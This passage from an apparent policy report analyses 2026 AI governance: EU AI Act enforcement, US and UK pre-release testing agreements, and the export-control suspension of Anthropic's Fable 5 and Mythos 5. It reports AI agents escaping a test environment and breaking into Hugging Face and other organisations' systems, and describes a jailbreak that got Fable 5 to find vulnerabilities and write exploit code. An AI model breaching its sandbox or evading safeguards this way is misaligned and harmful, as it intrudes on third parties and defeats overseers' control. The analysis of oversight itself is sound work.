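The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Commission's enforcement powers have been in force since 2 August 2026 and apply first to newer models. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

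Enforcement usually starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission can evaluate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the Commission can demand. The Commission can require access to the weights, the source code and the hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company cannot learn which tests they run.

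The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must check their independence, including whether they have had contracts with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the company under evaluation can object to the choice. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have similar access but would be there all the time, rather than coming in for a particular evaluation as the Commission's evaluators do.

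If an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company, as it may before a restriction or recall. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure, without waiting for a full case.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum depends on its worldwide annual turnover:

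maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × turnover) and €15 million

For a small developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3 percent would be €6 million, so the €15 million figure applies and the fine could reach 7.5 percent of turnover. For a large developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is 3 percent, or €1.5 billion. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

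The maximum fine is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags when a company is growing quickly. A developer whose turnover tripled from €10 billion to €30 billion would face a maximum of €300 million, or 1 percent of its current turnover. A fine of that size might not outweigh the gain from releasing a valuable model early. For the largest developers, the power to keep a model off the European market is probably the stronger threat.

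Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The fine must reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the Office, had found the Office's approach very cooperative until then. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but a company that ignored one could face a fine.

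Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. It asked them to supply those summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law.

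The safety questions followed two incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. In September the Commission was building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, etailment reported in *EU-Kommission* (2026).

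By October the Commission had turned to the incidents themselves. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. On 6 November the Commission also asked the companies how many incidents had happened, which took place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

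Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires. She said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reported her view that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so the duty to monitor models may matter more than the deadline for reporting.

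The case also exposed a dispute over how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that the exemption covers these incidents. However, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not apply here, because the agents reached the computers of real organisations. But the companies never meant to test there. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office's powers would begin only after a dangerous stage of a model's development has ended.

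By early December, the only enforcement steps the Commission had made public were requests for information, although some reports called the October requests an investigation. Virkkunen described such requests as the usual first step and said the Commission could open investigations. The AI Office had also created a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on others' models, and had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These give the office sources of evidence that do not depend on the developer.

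### Other ways to write a standard

A code is only one kind of text, and others can change much faster or carry more legal weight.

| Text | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Drafters convened by the AI Office, with approval by the Commission and the AI Board | Months; the first version took nine |
| The 10^25 presumption | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Months |
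| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Usually years |
| A developer's own safety framework | The developer | Days |
| Industry draft, such as the jailbreak severity scale | The companies drafting it | Days or weeks while it remains a draft |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the law treats it as compliant on the points the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The code does not give that presumption, and the Act treats it as a temporary measure until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. Harmonised standards are slow to write because the standards bodies work by consensus among many national delegations, and they missed a 2025 deadline for their standards on high-risk AI systems.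 Companies also supply many of the experts, so moving from a code to a standard would not end the argument over industry influence.

A developer's own safety framework is the easiest text to revise. The company can add a test within days of finding a new danger, but it can remove a promise just as quickly. Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. California lets developers decide what to change but requires large ones to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The public therefore learns when a promise is weakened, though possibly after the change has taken effect.

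Companies can also write a draft together and offer it to government. Anthropic began one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google after a dispute over a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic suspended both. It later argued that the technique was minor because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for judging how serious the technique was.

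Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available.
- Breadth: how many different attacks the same technique makes possible.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a real attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

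A jailbreak that works on the first attempt, appears on a public forum and helps even experts attack many kinds of system would score high on all four of the scale's criteria and need an urgent response. The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic promised to start preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak in the most severe class. It described the scale as a work in progress and called for regulation to codify the resulting rules for all frontier developers.

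The companies that wrote the scale also had an interest in low scores, which support keeping a model on sale. The June proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores, who would assign them in a dispute, or what score would justify government action. An authority could adopt the criteria and make those three decisions itself, which would use the companies' expertise without letting them rule on their own models.

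The authority would also need to be careful with the first criterion, capability gain, because it is measured relative to what other tools can do. When rivals release equally capable models, the same jailbreak gets a lower score even though an attacker can do just as much damage with it. If the authority acted only on the score, it could respond less as dangerous capabilities spread, so it should also record what the jailbroken model can do in absolute terms.

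## Agreeing terms for government testing before release

Testers can use a safety standard to decide what to look for, but they also need access to the model. The European Commission can demand access by law, but the American and British governments have relied on agreements with developers. The terms of those agreements largely determine what testers can find and what happens after testing.

### The American and British agreements

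The American arrangements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding and gave the institute access to models before and after public release.

Both companies had renegotiated their deals by the time CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major American labs were now taking part, but its list left out Meta. CAISI still had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. The administration has therefore been able to rename the centre, redirect its work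 and renegotiate its agreements without a vote in Congress.

UK AISI also works through memoranda. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding, and allows for a new programme to share technical information. It also leaves future government purchasing decisions open. This clause is useful because a developer hoping to win public contracts might otherwise find it hard to refuse testers' requests.

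In December 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the UK technology secretary, Liz Kendall, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which promises the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. A separate research agreement covers shared data and joint publications. That agreement built on two years of joint work, including model testing, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

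### The terms to settle

A developer and a government negotiating an agreement have at least eight terms to settle, and they usually want different things from each.

| Term | What the developer tends to want | What the government tends to want |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | A short list, fixed in advance | Any model that might be dangerous, including one used only inside the company |
| How early | Tests on a finished model, shortly before launch | Enough time to change the model or the launch plan |
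| Safeguards | Tests of the product that customers will use | A version without safeguards as well |
| Weights and logs | Remote access to a model on its own servers, with a record of use | Deep access, without the company reading secret test questions |
| Secrecy | A few named testers and strict limits on what they do with the results | Freedom to share findings between agencies |
| Publication | A veto, or at least a chance to correct errors | Freedom to warn the public |
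| Length of testing | A fixed deadline | More time if a test turns up something unexpected |
| A bad result | Advice that it may take or leave | A delay until the company has fixed the problem |

The 2024 memoranda covered "major new models", a phrase from the institute quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. A developer might argue that a new version is only a minor update even if it is much better at hacking. A clearer clause would cover any model that beats its predecessor by an agreed margin on agreed tests, whatever its name. The deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, wants broader access, to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

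The timing of tests is hard to settle because a model can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and an agreement limited to the weeks before a launch might not have covered those agents. A developer can fairly object that an unfinished model changes from week to week, so early results go out of date. The two sides could agree to a first round of tests when the company starts using the model internally and a shorter round on the version it plans to release.

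Testers need the finished version of a model as well as one without safeguards, so that they can see how well the safeguards hold. UK AISI has had both kinds of access. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for biological risks in 2025, it used "helpful-only" variants, which do not refuse dangerous requests. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it could also read the reasoning of the model that OpenAI used as a safety monitor. Developers have good reason to care how the government describes such tests, since a result from a model without safeguards may alarm customers who will never use that version. The agreement can require whoever publishes a result to state which safeguards were on.

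None of the announcements about these agreements mentions handing over model weights, and testers can do a lot without them. The UK AI Security Institute said Anthropic and OpenAI provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In some tests, the evaluators could also see live signals from classifiers, the smaller models that flag dangerous requests, which helped them find more sophisticated weaknesses.

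Logs can expose the government's secrets as well as the company's. If the developer hosts the model, it can probably read the testers' questions, and a question about a weapon may reveal classified knowledge. NIST said CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments. This may solve the problem, but it could require the developer to put a copy of its model on government computers.

Secrecy terms also have to cover the evaluators. Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests and send feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security experts. A developer will want to know who they are and whether they could later work for a rival. But a strict rule on past employment would exclude some of the best-qualified people. In April 2026, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was forced out after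 four days. White House officials were concerned about his Anthropic ties, even though he had given up his equity in the company to take the job.

Existing arrangements are weakest on publication. Google DeepMind (2025) promised joint reports with UK AISI, but a joint report needs the company's agreement. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations. A fair compromise would let the agency publish a summary after a fixed period, such as 60 days. The developer could ask for redactions to protect trade secrets but could not block publication of the findings.

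A deadline protects the developer from an agency that never finishes. But a developer could use up most of the testing period by providing slow or broken access, so the period should start when the testers confirm that their access works.

Developers have responded well to problems that were easy to fix. In 2025, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take remote control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. UK AISI's biological tests found more than a dozen weaknesses, which also led to fixes.

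A harder case is a model whose capabilities are dangerous even though it has no fault to fix. None of the announcements covers what the developer must do then, but an agreement could. For example, the developer could promise to delay release for 14 days after a serious finding, respond in writing, and allow a second test. The developer would still make the final decision, but the government would have time to use any legal powers it had.

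The agreement should also cover what happens after a model passes testing. A person close to Anthropic said in a report carried by the Miami Herald that the company's Fable 5 had passed government testing and received approval before its release, but the Commerce Department restricted the model three days later. A developer may reasonably ask the government to promise to act against a tested model only on new evidence, and to explain that evidence to the company.

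### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a second route for government testing, with different officials in charge. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking skills and a voluntary framework for early access. It gave the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role.

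The text of the order, which the White House published, sets out these steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capabilities reach a threshold set through the benchmarking process.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the head of CISA.
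3. If the model is covered, the developer may use the scheme's 30 days of government access and joint choice of trusted partners.

The order does not specify how long partners should have the model before its public release. The 30 days come before the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 March and uses the full period, partners can have it from 31 March, and the developer decides when to release it to everyone else.

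Under the earlier 90-day draft, the partners in this example might have waited until 30 May. The longer period would have given officials more time to find and repair vulnerabilities in government systems. But it would have cost the developer two more months of sales in a market where a model can lose its lead within months.

The designation covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements, which extend to biological and chemical risks. The government will share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning why.

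The order does not create mandatory licensing, but it does not ban it either. It preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after the order. The order also creates no right to sue the government, so a developer that wants a remedy if officials leak its secrets would need to write one into a separate contract.

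The law firm Skadden thought the voluntary framework could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight. The firm's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 4 August the White House reviewed the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it and that only companies that might take part would know the details.

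Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions and the exact threshold secret, since they could show an attacker which skills the government fears most. The case seems weaker for the deadlines, the appeal process and the list of responsible officials.

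The day before the meeting, five senators had asked the administration for most of this information. They requested the public standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so and the names of the agencies responsible (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked how a company could get notice, present technical evidence and appeal. The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days and argued that a rigorous process would ultimately need a statute. They worried that customers who could not predict whether an American model would stay available might choose a Chinese one.

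Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The June order makes no exception for open-weight models, and its clause on licensing covers "publication" as well as release. Outsiders cannot check whether the framework exempts open-weight models as long as it remains secret.

### GPT-5.6 from request to release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through government review in June and July 2026, before the framework was ready. The main events were:

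- **Early June:** OpenAI was already previewing the model to the government, including at meetings that its chief executive, Sam Altman, held at the White House.
- **24 June:** Altman told staff that OpenAI would start with a limited preview because the government had asked for one. He also discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.
- **25 June:** In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.
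- **26 June:** OpenAI gave about 20 approved companies access. It did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisations they were, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted.
- **7 July:** A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company announced a public launch that night. CAISI had done more testing by then, and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.
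- **9 July:** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, 13 days after the preview began.

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Its source said the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI, however, found that the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks, and placed it below the "critical" cyber level in its safety framework.

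### How voluntary was the GPT-5.6 preview?

OpenAI presented the limited preview as its own choice, made at the government's request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company called the preview a short-term step and the best route to a wider release within weeks. It added that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

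OpenAI's public and private descriptions differ on how much say the government had over which partners took part. The public statement says only that OpenAI had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it gave notice. Altman's memo describes approval of each customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes something in between, in which OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. If officials could reject a name, they had a power that the June order had not given them.

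Reports also differ on what Lutnick told Altman. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites sources who say he warned Altman not to release the model without approval from government agencies. Axios's source gave a milder account, in which Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Both accounts come from anonymous sources, but in both Lutnick expected approval before release.

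The White House denied that OpenAI needed any approval. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That accurately describes the June order. But Lutnick's department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models less than two weeks before he spoke to Altman, and OpenAI had no assurance that the department would not do the same again.

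OpenAI was working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, and it had expected that it might need to stagger the launch. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the preview to about 20 companies, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported. The early briefings therefore look voluntary, while the restrictions on customers look much closer to a condition of release, although nobody outside the talks can know what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

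Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, described the government's approach as a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing powers. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called it informal licensing without consistent rules. An ordinary licensing law would at least specify what a company had to prove and how it could appeal. OpenAI had neither protection, but it got an answer in about two weeks, and a formal licensing process might take longer.

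The public also learned little about what the review achieved. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify them. He welcomed government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). In their letter, the senators also asked what legal authority officials relied on when they requested changes to a model, including informally, and how they recorded those requests.

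A written request would remove much of the doubt about whether a company is taking part voluntarily. It could state what the government wants, for how long, which official is asking, and whether any legal power would apply if the company refused. The government could publish the request after the model's release, with sensitive details removed.

### Testing after the framework

Early access continued after GPT-5.6. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. In September, however, the American and British testing arrangements conflicted. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get access to new models from the two companies, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The US government had reportedly asked to test models before UK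 AISI did. UK AISI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The British government could not force either company to hand over a model. Even a promise of "priority" access, such as Google DeepMind's, may be worth little if another government wants to go first and has more power over the company. A developer that deals with both governments could ask them to test at the same time. If that is impossible, the agreements should at least specify which government goes first and how soon the other can start.

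In the United States, CAISI's move towards the White House affects who handles test results. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think a closer link to the president could give the centre more influence and money. Developers negotiating new terms should ask who will receive their test results and who can change the conclusions.

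## Deciding who can delay, stop or recall a model

Testing can uncover a danger that a developer does not want to fix, and some dangers appear only after customers have the model. Someone then needs the power to stop the model. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a government intervention took a generally available model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, offline for the first time in June 2026. The related Claude Mythos 5 went offline with it.

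### What a halting power needs

A delay keeps a model from customers who do not have it yet. A stop takes away a model that customers already use, and a recall also tries to recover copies. A stop can break every product that depends on the model. Delays usually do the least damage, so an authority can justify one on weaker evidence.

A law that grants any of these powers should settle seven matters:

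- Trigger: the event or finding that allows the authority to act.
- Evidence standard: how sure the authority must be, and whether anyone independent must check the evidence.
- Notice: what the authority tells the developer and its customers, and how long before the order takes effect.
- Scope: which models, users and functions the order covers.
- Right of reply: the developer's chance to see the evidence and answer it.
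- Review: who can overturn the order, and how soon.
- Restoring access: what the developer must do to have the order lifted, and when the order expires if nobody acts.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

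On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about the method his company's researchers had found to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and it applied "until further notice", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

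Commerce eased the restrictions on 26 June with a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. These partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

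Access to the more powerful model resumed first because Anthropic could name the organisations using it. An authority can restore access in stages if the developer knows its customers, which is a reason to require good customer records for the most dangerous models.

### Why a bar on foreign nationals stopped everyone

The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone.

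Checking only its own account holders would not have been enough for Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the controls could also cover people who reached the models through another company's software. If an American retailer built Fable 5 into a sales tool and a Canadian employee in Ohio used it, Anthropic would see a request from the retailer but would not know who typed it.

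Customers had little warning. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute that evening, and he lost access at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). That was more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived, so even a company that complies with an order the same day may leave a dangerous model running for hours.

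The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) pointed out that a control on the weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A better order would have included an exemption from the start for staff working on the repair, under supervision if necessary.

The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it does not fully explain why the order included Mythos 5. An earlier dispute may explain this. In The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, two White House officials said Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and about 50 more then got access. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Officials said Anthropic took days to identify the new recipients. A person close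 to Anthropic denied that it had withheld a partner's name and said it quickly revoked the Korean company's access.

### How strong was the evidence?

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not give the evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

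The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks, defending the administration, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were already known and that other models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

Some outside experts supported Anthropic. The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic and White House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions* reports that Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity specialist who reviewed the jailbreak report, thought it described ordinary defensive work. She was among more than 100 security experts and technology executives who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders.

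Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier works in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of protection against others. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, whose weakness had supposedly justified the order. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting a favourable one.

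The government still had a reasonable case for acting before it was sure. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and only safeguards blocked those abilities in the public version. Officials who learned of one bypass on Thursday could not know by Friday whether attackers would find a broader one. As Just Security noted, an attacker also does not need a model's weights to benefit from it, because access to its answers may be enough.

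A simple comparison shows how little certainty a short stop may need. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm per day that stopping the model would prevent if it is, and *C* the daily cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose stopping a model costs $40 million a day and would prevent $2 billion of harm a day if the danger is real. Stopping it then breaks even at a 2 percent chance of danger. If attackers could get 95 percent of the same help from other models, stopping this one would prevent only $100 million of harm a day, and the break-even probability would rise to 40 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why Anthropic's comparison with rival models mattered so much. Anthropic could have been right about the size of the bypass and still lost the argument if no other model had offered similar help.

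The same calculation supports a low standard of evidence for the first few days and a higher one for any extension, because the government has less excuse for relying on suspicion once investigators have had time to test the claim.

### Warning and the right of reply

Anthropic had some chance to reply before the letter arrived. Amodei took part in three calls with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and argued that the concerns rested on a misunderstanding. Politico's reporting, summarised in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, contains conflicting accounts of how quickly he could be reached. Officials said they were told he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first contacted him around noon and he joined a call within about 75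 minutes.

On that timing, Anthropic had roughly four hours to answer before the letter came. That might be reasonable in an emergency if the company had the evidence in writing, but a developer cannot test a jailbreak well from a verbal description. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and that the company refused.

Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. One told Fox Business that its "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Others accused it of releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up the clearinghouse described in the June executive order, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. That complaint is weak because the order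 gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process, and only a week had passed.

Regulators with the power to halt a model should judge its danger separately from its developer's cooperation. Otherwise they could halt a safe model because its developer has bad relations with them, while a better-connected rival keeps a more dangerous one on sale. Poor cooperation can still justify a quicker order if it leaves officials unable to assess the danger.

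### Getting the order lifted

The letter included instructions for applying for a licence, but no end date. An anonymous official told The Washington Post that the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic had accounted for everyone who received Mythos and had strengthened Fable 5's protections. Outsiders could not tell how much stronger those protections had to be.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the missing details (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to remedy it. They requested an answer by 26 June.

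When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is awkward because the administration had disclaimed any licensing of models ten days before the restrictions began.

On the same day, Anthropic committed to give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help evaluators, provide computing power for government research, and notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. It described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Nothing it published shows whether any of them was a condition of lifting the order. A public decision listing the conditions would have made this clear and shown other developers what the government expected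 of them.

Court review was slow. The first legal challenge came on 23 June from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the government's authority and said that losing access was making its business less viable. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Even a short order can do a lot of damage before a judge reviews it, so a law that allows the government to halt a model needs to require court review within days.

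### Export controls as a safety tool

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations also allow it to require a licence from a particular company if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. Commerce imposes this requirement through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

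Export law can apply inside the United States because the deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Whether answering someone's prompt releases any technology is disputed.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that access to the model is probably not an export, because the user never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked the power to control it.

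Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy a model by distillation, collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. But the regulations do not treat sharing a program's object code, the version a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein raised the possibility that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a regulated item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking certain answers, but the letter restricted the models themselves.

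Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, while Mayer Brown called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Even if the courts eventually accept Commerce's reading, export control is a poor fit for most safety problems:

- It sorts users by nationality. An American criminal could exploit a jailbreak just as easily as a foreign one.
- It covers transfers to foreign persons, so it would not stop a developer's American staff from training a dangerous model or testing it carelessly.
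- It may be of little use against open-weight models, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated.
- It does not require the government to show that a model's safeguards are inadequate, so it gives the developer no clear standard to meet.

The main advantage of export control is speed. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called it the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department publish a control describing the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know where the threshold was. Commerce could do this without a new statute.

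### Two designs for a better power

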